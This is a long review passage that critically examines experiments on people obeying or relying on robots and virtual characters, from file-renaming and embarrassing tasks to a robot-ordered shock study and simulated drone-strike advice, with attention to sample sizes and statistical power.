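The 2016 article's human and Nao figures match those of 2013 exactly and almost certainly come from the same people. Cormier co-wrote the article, which presents a series of experiments. The percentages also suggest that the Nao results came from an earlier group, since the rates for the disc and the server fit groups of eight (3 of 8 and 4 of 8), while the Nao's 46 percent fits 6 of 13 but is impossible in a group of 8 or 16. The 2016 article therefore does not independently confirm that people obey a human more than a robot. The whole Manitoba series seems to have only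 one group who took orders from a man, about 14 people, and every comparison between human and machine depends on that group. The comparisons with the disc and the server are weaker still, because the researchers tested those machines later, on other people.

Groups of eight are also too small to show that a robot's body makes no difference, because two groups of that size must differ by at least five people for the result to be statistically significant. If two of eight people obeyed the disc and six of eight obeyed the server, obedience would be three times as high for the server, but the difference would not be significant. The results do suggest that a machine needs no face or arms to keep some people at a dull task, since several participants continued when the machine in charge was a vacuum cleaner.

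The protests suggest differences between the machines that the obedience rates do not show. People typically protested more strongly to the server than to the other machines, and about half of them still finished. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the server had more authority. This is reasonable, because it takes more pressure to keep someone in the task after a long argument than after a mild complaint. But people may also have protested more strongly because the server, a box with lights, was easier to be blunt with.

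Participants also protested less when they thought the robot was autonomous than when they thought someone was controlling it. The confrontation account, that people hold back to avoid offending a person, would lead us to expect the opposite. With so few participants, this result is at most a reason to test that account again.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people see in the robot than on its body or autonomy. The evidence is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. People who spent 80 minutes renaming files for a robot vacuum cleaner may have seen it as an authority because they had already obeyed it.

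### The Polish replication

More than a decade after the first experiment, a team at SWPS University in Poland repeated the comparison between a human and a robot. The team included Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, whose work on Milgram appears in the previous section. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023) describes an earlier shock experiment in which they and Konrad Maj put a robot in the experimenter's role.

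Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to a robot or a human and again had them change file extensions, according to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*. The robot was a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about as tall as a young child and roughly twice the height of Nao. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, the researchers found that 75 percent of those assigned to the human obeyed, compared with 63 percent of those assigned to the robot.

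Obedience to the robot was "notably lower" according to the abstract, but "slightly lower" according to Maj in the university's account. Neither text gives the number of participants or a significance test. If each group had 40 people, as most of Milgram's did, a gap of 12 points or more would occur about one time in four even if people obeyed humans and robots equally. A gap of this size would need about 115 people in each group to reach the usual threshold of significance.

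The Polish result does not contradict the Canadian one. Manitoba's groups were so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 72 points, a range that includes Poland's 12. The experiments also differed in country, in the human experimenter and in what set off the prods, so the smaller gap may not be due to Pepper's size or to people having become used to talking machines since 2013. People in Manitoba received a prod only when they tried to quit, while in Poland any sign of reluctance was enough, such as a pause of more than ten seconds. Someone who stopped to stretch could therefore receive a prod without wanting to leave, and going back to work afterwards would show little obedience.

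In the Polish study, participants renamed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot, about 37 percent fewer. They averaged 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 under the robot. The 82-second average cannot describe a typical participant, because 224 files at that rate would take more than five hours. A few extremely slow participants probably raised it. Part of the difference in files renamed may just reflect the lower obedience under the robot, because people who quit early rename fewer files.

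If people who stayed also slowed down, they may have been quietly resisting the robot, like the participants in Milgram's telephone condition who kept using the lowest switch. Counting only who stayed to the end would miss this resistance and overstate the robot's power. But slow work could also have innocent causes. For example, some people may have spent more time looking at the talking robot than at their files because it was a novelty.

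### What boredom can show

The file-renaming task is a fair test of whether a machine can keep people working when they would rather leave. The Manitoba experiment shows that it can, at least for some people and for up to 80 minutes. This finding is useful for understanding workplaces, where much of what managers demand is tedious but harmless. Young and Cormier concluded that robots might take over some of managers' simpler tasks.

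We learn much less about Milgram's question from the file-renaming task, because the only person who suffers is the participant. Milgram's teachers had to choose between the experimenter's wishes and another person's safety, whereas people who rename files are giving up their own free time, which they are entitled to do. A person who stays an extra half hour to help with research has done nothing wrong, and may have been generous. Young and Cormier write that people followed the robot "even against their own judgment," but those people acted against a preference, and none of them had to judge that renaming files was wrong.

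Boredom also builds up differently from moral conflict. At 150 volts, the learner demanded to be let out, which gave Milgram's participants a new reason to refuse. The file task has no comparable event, so continuing never becomes plainly worse than before, and giving in means only a few more minutes of work each time.

Adding a victim might widen the gap in obedience between human and robot experimenters, since people may doubt that a robot understands pain and refuse it much more readily when someone else's safety is at stake. But the gap might also shrink, because a person absorbed in a victim's distress may pay little attention to who is giving the orders. Researchers could help settle this by leading participants to believe that each renamed file erased part of a stranger's work. Participants would then have a moral reason to stop, and an ethics board would have little to object to.

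## Robots and virtual characters that asked for odd, embarrassing or improper acts, 2011 to 2021

In other experiments, robots and virtual characters asked people to do things that were strange, embarrassing or wrong, such as throwing away books, dancing like a chicken or hurting another robot. Two of these experiments compared a machine with a human, and people went about equally far for both, whereas more people obeyed the human when the task was the tedious one of renaming files. But few participants clearly wanted to refuse, so most of these experiments measured compliance or reliance on advice rather than obedience.

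Embarrassment appears to be a weak reason to stop. The Manitoba researchers were looking for a task that people would want to quit, and tried having them sing in differently pitched voices. According to Menne (2020), in *Facing Social Robots*, everyone continued for the full 20 minutes without protest.

### Books in the trash

In 2011, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues published an experiment in which a humanoid robot asked people to move books. Some had the robot in the room with them, while others saw it on live video. Most of its requests were ordinary, but one was to put books in a trash can. Participants were more likely to do this when the robot was physically present.

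The researchers added three-dimensional information to the video in case the robot's gestures were harder to read on a flat screen, but people were still more likely to do as the robot asked when it was in the room. With ordinary requests, people cooperated readily either way. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen.

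This fits the confrontation account. But Bainbridge and colleagues used the trash can request to study trust, and some participants may have assumed the robot had a good reason for it. Those participants would have been complying with an odd request rather than obeying against their will.

### Embarrassing tasks

In an experiment published in 2017, Menne had either a human or a Nao, the small humanoid from the first Manitoba experiment, give people eight tasks that began with taking a sip of water and became steadily more uncomfortable. Participants had to imitate an ape, tear a page out of a book, pick their nose and say something really insulting to the instructor. Seventy-seven percent did everything the human asked, and 76 percent did everything the robot asked.

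These figures are imprecise, since even with 50 people under each instructor, results this close would be compatible with a true gap of up to about 17 percentage points in either direction. Participants also took longer to react to the robot's commands, perhaps because they were more reluctant to follow them or needed more time to understand a robot's speech.

In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) ran a longer version with a virtual character. They told 60 women, mostly first-semester psychology students, that they were helping to evaluate a new creativity test. Each woman sat alone in a laboratory and took instructions over video chat from "Gloria Smith," who was an animated character for half of them and an amateur actor for the other half. The researchers left men out because men in a pilot study had found the tasks less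 uncomfortable.

The 18 tasks were ordered by how uncomfortable women in the pilot had rated them, except for the last. The early ones, such as listing uses for a brick, suited the cover story. Later the women had to do the chicken dance, pull a condom over a banana and gallop across the room like a horse. The final task was to pocket a pen on the way out.

Of the 60 women, 27 (45 percent) completed every task. They completed an average of 14.3 tasks under the virtual character and 14.4 under the human. Schneeberger and colleagues calculated that the data were four to five times as likely if the type of instructor made no difference as if it did. But with 30 women in each group, the study could have missed a true difference of two or three tasks.

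Some of the women who stopped did so for reasons other than embarrassment. Nine of the 33 refused the sixth task, telling their favorite joke, and some of them may not have had one. Ten refused to throw a coffee cup on the floor, though women in the pilot had rated this less uncomfortable than insulting the instructor, a task at which no more than six stopped. They may also have thought it wrong to throw a cup that belonged to someone else.

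The instructor, Gloria, also applied little pressure. If a woman didn't do a task, Gloria asked whether she didn't want to do it after all, then reworded the instruction, and ended the session if she still refused. A woman who gave in after this prompting was obeying in the strict sense. But the results do not separate these women from those who never objected, so the 45 percent is best read as a rate of compliance.

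### Improper requests

Asking people to do things they consider wrong is closer to what Milgram studied. Aroyo, Kyohei and colleagues (2018), in *Will People Morally Crack Under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, used an android that looks like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese roboticist and one of the paper's co-authors. Participants thought they were assessing how well the android could teach. It made 14 requests, each morally harder to accept than the last, and repeated them more insistently when participants did not comply. Participants complied even with some requests they considered immoral.

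This experiment is therefore arguably a better measure of obedience than the creativity test. But the researchers counted a response as positive if the person either said yes or started to do what the android asked, and saying yes to an improper request is easier than carrying it out. The android also had the face of a famous professor, whose reputation may have given it authority that an ordinary robot would lack.

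In a later experiment, Menne had a Nao instruct 119 people to mistreat another robot, a toy dinosaur called Pleo. Participants were supposed to teach Pleo to come and to sing. Pleo never learned, and each time it failed, Nao told them to punish it by shaking it by the tail or the head. For half the participants, Pleo was switched on and cried out when they shook it. All but one person did as Nao said.

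Nao could use all four of Milgram's prods, including the direct order missing in Manitoba, but never did because nobody protested. Participants reported more empathy for the Pleo that cried out than for the one that was switched off, but they did not hesitate significantly longer before shaking it. They knew that Pleo was a machine, and several gave this as a reason for going ahead. Shaking a robot is easier than hurting a person, and without protests there is little sign that participants wanted to refuse.

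### Putting the robot in charge

If people obey machines because they see them as authorities, they should be more likely to obey a robot that has a stronger claim to authority. Menne tested this in the Pleo experiment. Nao introduced itself to some participants as the experimenter, and they read an article describing it as highly intelligent. It introduced itself to the others as an assistant, and their article said it followed a fixed script. Only one of the 119 participants refused, so the experiment could not show whether the robot's apparent authority affected obedience. The two groups also rated Nao about equally autonomous, perhaps because everyone could see the cable attached to its head.

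Some participants were thinking of other people when they obeyed. One did so "for the human experimenters whom I hoped to help," much like some participants in Manitoba.

In a field experiment published in 2018, Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney tried to remove the researcher altogether. They recruited nobody in advance and stationed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, at the exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. The robot told people in a low voice that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 meters away. People had enough room to walk around it and leave.

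In the milder version, the robot held a sign saying the exit was closed and only spoke to people, and 29 of 37 (78 percent) took the other exit. In the more forceful version, it had no sign but spread its arms and made itself taller when someone kept approaching. People rated this version as more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60 percent) did as it said.

The show of force clearly did not increase compliance. It may even have reduced it, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), and the sign may have made the milder robot more believable. The experiment had no human guard for comparison, so it is unclear whether 60 percent is high or low for a request that requires a 30-meter walk.

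Most of the people who turned away were probably not obeying in Milgram's sense. They had just heard that an exit was closed, which was useful information if true, and had little reason to refuse. Agrawal and Williams also suspected that people followed the robot more because they trusted it than because it had authority.

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto found that a robot had less influence when it was in charge than when it was a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that a Pepper robot ran the session alone for half of their 32 participants, some of whom looked around for the missing human. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants worked on memory tasks and puzzles, gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

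The helper was about 60 percent persuasive for both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded around 25 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Saunderson suggested that men may have felt threatened by a robot with authority over them. But if the groups were evenly split, only about eight men took instructions from the robot in charge, so the difference between men and women needs a larger test.

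According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Pepper also controlled money, offering participants rewards for correct answers in one round and threatening penalties for wrong ones in another. Saunderson thinks the robot in charge was less persuasive because people had no history with robots and no sense of having anything in common with them, so they did not see it as a legitimate authority.

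Another explanation is that a human had vouched for the helper. Participants who met Saunderson knew that a researcher had chosen Pepper to assist them, whereas those who found Pepper alone had to judge for themselves whether it was competent. The experiment changed both the robot's role and the human's presence, so its results can't separate these explanations. It also measured reliance on advice, because participants were trying to get the right answer and could ignore Pepper's suggestion without defying anyone. People who resent a bossy adviser may still find it hard to refuse orders from someone with authority over them.

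### Following a robot that had failed

In the best-known example of people following a robot too readily, from 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building and then staged a fire emergency with smoke. The robot pointed them toward a back exit, although they could have left through a proper fire exit. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly as a guide only minutes before. However, the robot did not give them an order that they wanted to refuse.

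The participants wanted to get out, and the robot seemed to be showing them how, so they were relying on its advice. Their behavior would be evidence of obedience only if they had thought the robot was wrong, tried to go the other way and then given in when it insisted. Those who had seen the robot fail had a reason to check its directions, so their behavior also looks like automation bias.

Robinette and colleagues asked participants whether their decision showed that they trusted the robot. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, object that this wording may have steered the answers. In their own studies, they asked people why they would do what a robot said, without mentioning trust. Of 50 people asked online to imagine a fire alarm, 94 percent said they would follow a robot to the assembly point. Several said they would not know where else to go. Weerawardhana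 and colleagues conclude that people in danger may follow a robot because they feel they have no choice. This explains Robinette's experiment less convincingly, because participants there had another exit.

Of the same 50 people, 26 percent said they would hand over their ID to a robot that asked for it. This rose to 38 percent if they knew that a security guard had deployed the robot, which suggests that delegated authority makes people somewhat more willing to comply. But people are poor at predicting what they would do. When Menne described the Pleo scenario in a questionnaire, fewer than a quarter said they would definitely shake the dinosaur if Nao told them to, whereas nearly everyone did in the laboratory.

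### Why the human had no advantage

People went as far for a machine as for a human when the tasks were embarrassing, but not when they were renaming files. The reason is unclear, but it may be partly that each embarrassing task was over quickly. Giving in to Gloria meant a minute or so of awkwardness, while giving in to the robot in Manitoba could mean another hour of work. The Manitoba robot also had to argue with people who wanted to quit, and did so less well than the human experimenter, whereas a machine that only reads out the next task doesn't need to argue.

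Participants may also have complied mainly because of the cover story. A chicken dance makes some sense in a creativity test, whether a human or a machine asks for it. If participants accepted the purpose of the test, engaged followership would predict equal results for both. In Manitoba, the two groups heard slightly different cover stories.

Schneeberger and colleagues put both instructors on a screen, so the human lost any advantage of being in the room. This may have weakened the authority of the actor playing Gloria, just as Milgram's experimenter had less authority over the telephone. But Menne found equal results with a real robot, so video cannot be the whole explanation.

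Two effects may also have canceled out. People may feel less obliged to obey a machine but also less ashamed to make fools of themselves in front of one. Schneeberger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were less embarrassed when a technical box gave them a mock medical examination than when a humanoid robot did. But in their own experiment, shame and stress rose about equally under the virtual character and the human, which counts against this explanation.

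These experiments could easily have missed a small difference. With 30 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a gap of 40 percentage points in the share who finish, like the one in Manitoba, but would miss a gap of 12 points, like the one in Poland, more than four times in five. All four comparisons are compatible with a human advantage of about ten points. If that is the true size, chance inflated the gap in Manitoba's small groups, and the experiments with embarrassing tasks were too small to detect the advantage.

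## A robot orders electric shocks, 2023

The robot experiment closest to Milgram's own took place at SWPS University in Poland. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński had either a professor or a humanoid robot tell people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. In each group, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten switches. This is good evidence that most people will start hurting a stranger when a robot tells them to. But the groups were small and nearly everyone in both obeyed, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

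### What participants went through

Grzyb and colleagues used the 150-volt procedure, which stops at the tenth switch. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, they turned away volunteers who might know how Milgram's experiment worked, and the participants did not know that the learner was an actor. The robot did only what the researchers had planned.

Science in Poland does not name the robot's model, describe its voice or say whether someone controlled it from another room. Any of these could have affected the result. In Manitoba, the robot's small body, childlike voice and slow replies may all have made it easier to disobey.

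A later study from the same laboratory, comparing "teachers" and "examiners", describes the laboratory's procedure with a human experimenter, though the robot version may have differed in places. For that study, Grzyb and Dolinski advertised on a website for people seeking extra work and paid participants 100 złoty, a little over $20. They excluded students and graduates of the social sciences and anyone who seemed to know about psychological experiments. They also asked about physical and mental health, to avoid recruiting people who cope badly with stress. Participants were told at least three times, once in writing, that they could leave and keep the money.

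An actor of about 50 played the professor and sat about three meters from the participant. Each time the learner made a mistake, the professor told the participant to press the next switch. The learner grunted after the first three shocks and cried out in pain after the others, louder each time. If the participant hesitated, the professor used Milgram's four prods.

To spare participants further stress, Grzyb and Dolinski cut the learner's final cry, in which he demands to be let out. Burger had kept this demand, but the Polish participants heard only cries of pain. This may be one reason why 90 percent of them obeyed, compared with 70 percent of Burger's participants.

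Afterward, a clinical psychologist asked participants whether they had believed the shocks were real, and none had doubted it. The psychologist then explained the deception and apologized, and participants saw that the learner was unharmed. The psychologist also told them that most people press the last switch, but that they might want to consider whether they give in to pressure too easily. Even the shortened procedure can be upsetting. In an interview with Sankowska-Nazarewicz in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb recalled a woman who had pressed every switch in one of the laboratory's experiments. When she heard the explanation, she burst into tears and said that she had done what she was told all her life.

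### What 18 out of 20 can show

One person refused the professor at switch 7 (105 volts) and another at switch 9 (135 volts). Both people who refused the robot did so at switch 8 (120 volts). Four refusals are too few to show whether people resist a robot earlier or later than they resist a human.

The true obedience rates are also very uncertain, even though both groups had the same score, because each group had only 20 people. For 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval, or the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 70 to 97 percent. This uses the Wilson method, which works well for small groups. The interval for the difference between the two groups is about 21 percentage points in either direction, so the true rate could be 90 percent for a professor and about 70 percent for a robot, or the other way around.

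With 20 people in each group and 18 obeying the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. The same team later found that people obeyed a robot less by 12 points when the task was renaming files. If the true difference were the same for electric shocks, a drop from 90 to 78 percent, an experiment of this size would miss it about nine times out of ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 145 people in each group.

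If the true obedience rates were 90 and 50 percent, a gap as large as the one in the Manitoba experiment, an experiment of this size would have detected the difference about three times in four. Unless a human researcher was watching, the result is therefore some evidence against the view that people obey mainly to avoid a confrontation.

### Why a high rate hides differences

Obedience rates close to 90 percent are normal in the Polish version of the shock experiment. Rates this high can create a ceiling effect, in which so many people get the top score that the test can't separate those who would have gone further from those who only just reached it. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these experiments. The most recent, described in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026), compared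 a male and a female professor.

| Experiment | Experimenter | Pressed all ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| Doliński and colleagues | Human | 90% of 80 |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Professor | 90% of 20 |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Robot | 90% of 20 |
| Grzyb and Dolinski (examiners) | Professor | 90% of 40 |
| Petrova | Male professor | 90% of 40 |
| Petrova | Female professor | 88% of 40 |

These figures make it fairly safe to assume that about nine in ten people obey a human in this task. The robot's rate is still uncertain because only 20 people have taken orders from it.

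So many people obeyed the professor that the experiment could hardly have shown that a robot has more authority than a human. Even if all 20 people had obeyed the robot, compared with the 18 who obeyed the professor, the difference could easily have been due to chance. It would have been statistically significant only if 15 or fewer had obeyed the professor.

Grzyb's team has had this problem too. According to Petrova, the researchers suspected that so few refusals might hide subtle effects of the professor's sex, so they asked nearly 800 internet users to imagine the experiment and say when they would stop. The answers varied more, but the professor's sex still made no difference. Imagining the experiment is a poor substitute for taking part in it, since people are bad at predicting whether they would obey.

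The task can show a large effect, however. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz that the laboratory had tested about 700 people in 15 variations. In the variation that reduced obedience most, the participant and the learner filled in a short questionnaire on topics such as abortion and the death penalty, and the experimenter remarked that their answers matched by 98.4 percent. About half of these participants refused to go on. Spending two minutes persuading participants that the learner shared their opinions evidently reduced obedience far more than replacing the professor with a robot did.

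A high obedience rate also leaves it unclear how many participants wanted to stop. In the examiner group, the median number of prods was zero, so more than half of the 40 people never needed one. They may have been distressed and kept quiet, or they may have had little wish to refuse, which would make them compliant rather than obedient in the strict sense. If participants in the robot group behaved similarly, the 90 percent who obeyed include many whose obedience was never tested. The number of prods in that group and the length of people's pauses before each switch would help show how many wanted to stop.

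### The robot or the university?

Even if people obey a robot as readily as a professor, they may be obeying the researchers behind it. The robot gave its orders in a psychology experiment, so participants had good reason to think that the researchers had put it in charge. Someone who trusts the university may press the switch whether the order comes from a professor, a robot or a loudspeaker.

It is uncertain how much the institution matters. Birney and colleagues note that obedience fell to 48 percent when Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport. The original figure was 65 percent, and with 40 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Grzyb and Dolinski note that a marketing cover story did not lower obedience in Poland. It is possible that neither the robot nor the university did much to keep people going, and that they continued mainly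 because the shocks increased in small steps and a wall hid the learner.

To test this, an unknown company could run the sessions in a rented office instead of a university, with a robot in charge for some participants and a human for others. If obedience fell only under the robot, this would suggest that the robot's authority had come from the university, while the human had some authority of his own.

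Researchers could also have a human contradict the robot. When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts, almost everyone stopped, so participants would probably stop if a professor told them to, even if the robot told them to continue. That would reveal little about the robot. Researchers would learn more by having the robot tell participants to stop while the professor insisted that they continue. Participants who carried on would be treating the robot as a piece of equipment. If they stopped, the robot might have real authority, though people looking for an excuse to quit might accept one from anybody.

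In a third variation, participants would learn the rules and then work alone, with neither a human nor a robot in the room. According to SWPS University, people are more likely to obey when the experimenter sits beside them and the learner is in another room, so obedience should fall without an experimenter present. If nearly everyone still reached the tenth switch, the robot's presence would explain little of the 90 percent obedience rate recorded with it.

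### The researchers' conclusions and remedies

Maj, who supervised the experiment, told Science in Poland that, as far as the team knew, no earlier experiment had shown people hurting someone on a robot's orders. He added that people would inflict increasing pain if the robot kept raising its demands. The result supports both statements, at least up to 150 volts. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, seven in ten people would obey.

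Grzyb and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that participants reacted the same way whether a professor or a robot gave the instructions. Forty people are not enough to establish this. The team later found a difference in a file-renaming experiment, though it may be due to chance.

Equal rates of obedience could also have different causes. Some participants may have obeyed the robot because they doubted that the shocks were real. The laboratory's later participants had no such doubts, but they took their orders from a man. If the robot made the danger seem less real, just as many people could have reached the tenth switch even if the robot had less authority than the professor.

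Maj and his colleagues think that obeying robots can be good, for example when a robot keeps people away from an unexploded bomb. But they worry that people will come to trust robots more than humans, because robots gather information faster. Maj suggests programming robots to warn people that they can make mistakes, and teaching children from an early age not to trust robots unconditionally.

Both remedies are better suited to reliance on advice than to obedience. A warning that the robot may be wrong is useful to someone following its directions out of a building. The people in the shock experiment could already hear a man crying out in pain, and those who wanted to stop needed the courage to refuse more than they needed information about the robot.

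Even warnings may do little to reduce misplaced trust. In a virtual reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger after it had lost its way and admitted mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The admission may still have helped somewhat, since more people might have followed a robot that admitted nothing.

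Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz that he would also like to run a version in which participants can quit by pressing a large red button in front of them. He thinks the vast majority would then have no trouble stopping. Participants already sign a form that tells them they may leave, but few dare to say aloud that they want to. The button would also get around the ceiling effect, because if half of the participants quit under a professor, obedience to a robot could be clearly higher or lower.

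## Experiments built on military tasks: radar images and simulated drone strikes, 2019 to 2024

In one experiment, a robot coach pressed people to keep searching radar images for enemy vehicles. They worked for about ten more minutes, less than half as long as they did for a human coach. This mainly tested obedience, because participants had already asked to stop practicing. In another experiment, a robot disagreed with people about whether a drone had found enemies or civilians, and in most cases they changed their answer. This tested reliance on advice, because participants were unsure and wanted to answer correctly.

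Later experiments with military cadets compared machine advisers with human ones, which the drone experiment had not done. In two of them, the cadets followed a machine's advice about as often as a person's.

### A coach that kept people practicing

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues asked people to find four types of hostile vehicle in blurry radar images of terrain and buildings. Participants clicked on each suspected target, and a coach called "Alex" told them how many they had found. They were supposed to practice until they felt ready for a test with a pass mark of 850 points, but there was no test. After every 25 images they saw a score, which the researchers had made up so that it was always slightly above 850.

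Participants could press a button marked "Advance to Testing" at any time. The coach answered each of the first four presses with a prod modeled on Milgram's. The prods began with a polite request and ended with "it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice." The fifth press ended the session. The researchers measured how long participants worked between the first press and the fifth.

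This design avoids two weaknesses of the Manitoba experiment. The robots ran on their own program, so no hidden person gave the orders. The human coach kept to the script and stayed silent if a participant asked something the script did not cover, so she could not gain an advantage over the robots by arguing better.

Study 1 had 60 civilians, recruited on a university campus in the American Midwest. Their coach was a woman, a Nao or a Roomba that the researchers had disguised with a printed shell and a camera. Half had the coach in the room, and half saw the coach on live video. Study 2 had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, with all coaches in the room. Haring and colleagues had published part of the cadet data in 2019, so the two papers should count as one set of results.

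| Coach | Civilians: extra practice | Cadets: extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 seconds, 86 images | 1,656 seconds, 121 images |
| Nao | 574 seconds, 28 images | 527 seconds, 29 images |
| Modified Roomba | 588 seconds, 32 images | 685 seconds, 42 images |
| Baxter | Not tested | 469 seconds, 33 images |

In both studies, the gap between the human coach and each robot coach was far too large to be due to chance. The gap appeared only after people first asked to move on. Before that, they practiced for about nine minutes on average, whichever coach they had. Afterward, each prod from the human was followed by an average of five to seven more minutes of work, and each prod from a robot by a little over two.

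The robots did about equally well, although one was a disc and another was as tall as a man. This makes the Nao's small size a less likely reason for people's disobedience in Manitoba. Its childlike voice could still have mattered, since all the robots in the radar task shared one synthetic voice. Coaches were slightly more effective in the room. Civilians practiced for 936 seconds with a coach beside them and 700 with one on video, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practiced before the first prod.

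People who kept working for a robot found targets as accurately as those with the human coach, and cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao than with the human. There was no sign of the quiet resistance that may explain the slow file renaming in Poland.

The gap among civilians may be larger than these figures show. Haring and colleagues left out seven people who had not finished within the hour, and they may well have been the ones who obeyed longest. If most of them had the human coach, leaving them out would have lowered her average.

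### Cadets, rank and robots

Cadets did not obey the robots longer than civilians did, even though cadets learn to follow orders. They practiced for an average of 561 seconds under the robots, compared with 581 for civilians. Under a human, they practiced longer than civilians, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.065). The researchers did not formally compare the two studies, which differed in more than the participants. For example, half of the civilians had their coach on a screen.

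The civilians' human coach was also one of the researchers, while the cadets' was a fourth-year cadet, senior to most of the participants, who were mainly in their first year. She therefore had real rank as well as the authority the experimenter had delegated to her, whereas the robots had only the delegated authority. Military training may make people more obedient to superiors without making them more obedient to whatever a superior puts in charge, though a single senior cadet is weak evidence for this.

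### How much of the practice was obedience?

Participants had asked to move on to the test, not to leave, so their wish to stop was probably mild. In the second prod, they were told that they could do better, and anyone who believed this had a good reason to continue that had nothing to do with authority. In the third and fourth, they were told that their performance was good enough but that they had to continue anyway, so work done after those two prods is the better measure of obedience.

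It is also unclear how much of the extra practice was due to the robots. Even without a coach, somebody who presses a button and finds that the program will not let them advance may do a few more images before trying again. Haring and colleagues suggest testing people with no coach, which would show how much of the ten minutes people would have practiced anyway.

In interviews afterward, several participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. The researchers think this may have undermined the robots' authority, since people are less forgiving of machines that perform badly. But the human coach gave the same feedback, and people worked two to three times as long for her. The researchers suggest that social norms made up for her unhelpfulness.

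This result fits the view that people obey to avoid a confrontation. The experimenter had left and was secretly watching through a webcam. Some participants talked back to the robots in strong language, as people had in Manitoba. The result is harder to reconcile with engaged followership, because the practice had the same purpose under every coach. Defenders of that theory could reply that participants identified more with a fellow human, and especially with a fellow cadet.

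### A second opinion on whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in control of a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each one, eight aerial photographs appeared one after another for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on every photograph marked it as containing either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

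Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered and rated their confidence again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot could not interpret the images. It disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether an answer was correct.

To get participants to take the decisions seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so never firing would not keep everyone safe. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

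The first experiment had 135 undergraduates. About half sat near a humanoid robot 1.75 meters tall, and the rest saw it projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults took part online with one of three virtual robots. One was the same humanoid. Another was a machine with cameras and no face, which spoke in the same way. The third looked like that machine but gave its verdicts in a text box.

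Neither experiment required military experience. All the participants knew that the strikes were simulated, but they did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They reversed the decision about whether to kill at similar rates, 62 and 67 percent. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer.

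The robot's opinions made people much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72 percent of initial answers were correct, but only 54 percent of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot disagreed on half of the decisions, and the average loss over all decisions was about half as large.

The robot's body made no difference to how often people changed their minds, and its manner made only a small difference. People reversed 68 percent of their answers for the virtual humanoid, 69 percent for the talking machine and 65 percent for the text box. Removing the face and voice from such a system would therefore do little to reduce people's reliance on it.

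When the robot disagreed with them, participants were more willing to drop the answer "enemy," which meant a strike, than the answer "civilian." Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The result also suggests that people may resist advice to hold fire less than advice to attack.

### Did people trust the robot too much?

Holbrook and colleagues think people changed their answers because they believed the robot was competent, rather than because they were deferring to authority. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They gave these ratings after the task, when people who had followed the robot had a motive to think well of it. The interpretation is still plausible, because the robot gave no orders and had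 told participants that the decision was theirs.

People who switched their answer after a disagreement had also been less confident at the start, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer.

If a participant kept their answer, the robot applied a little pressure by repeating its disagreement just before they decided whether to fire. This could have made a few people give way, but most of those who changed their minds had already done so.

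It is harder to say whether they trusted the robot too much. The researchers argue that people might have noticed something was wrong, because the robot had said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But 12 decisions gave them little chance to notice. If a person is right 72 percent of the time and judges independently of a robot that is right 80 percent of the time, the two will disagree on about 37 percent of decisions. That is four or five out of 12, so six disagreements would not look suspicious.

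The result is a weak example of automation bias. Switching was sensible for people who believed that the robot was better at the task. Their mistake was believing this with no evidence of how well it performed. They could not have avoided the error by checking more carefully, because the symbol had disappeared and they had only their memory to go on.

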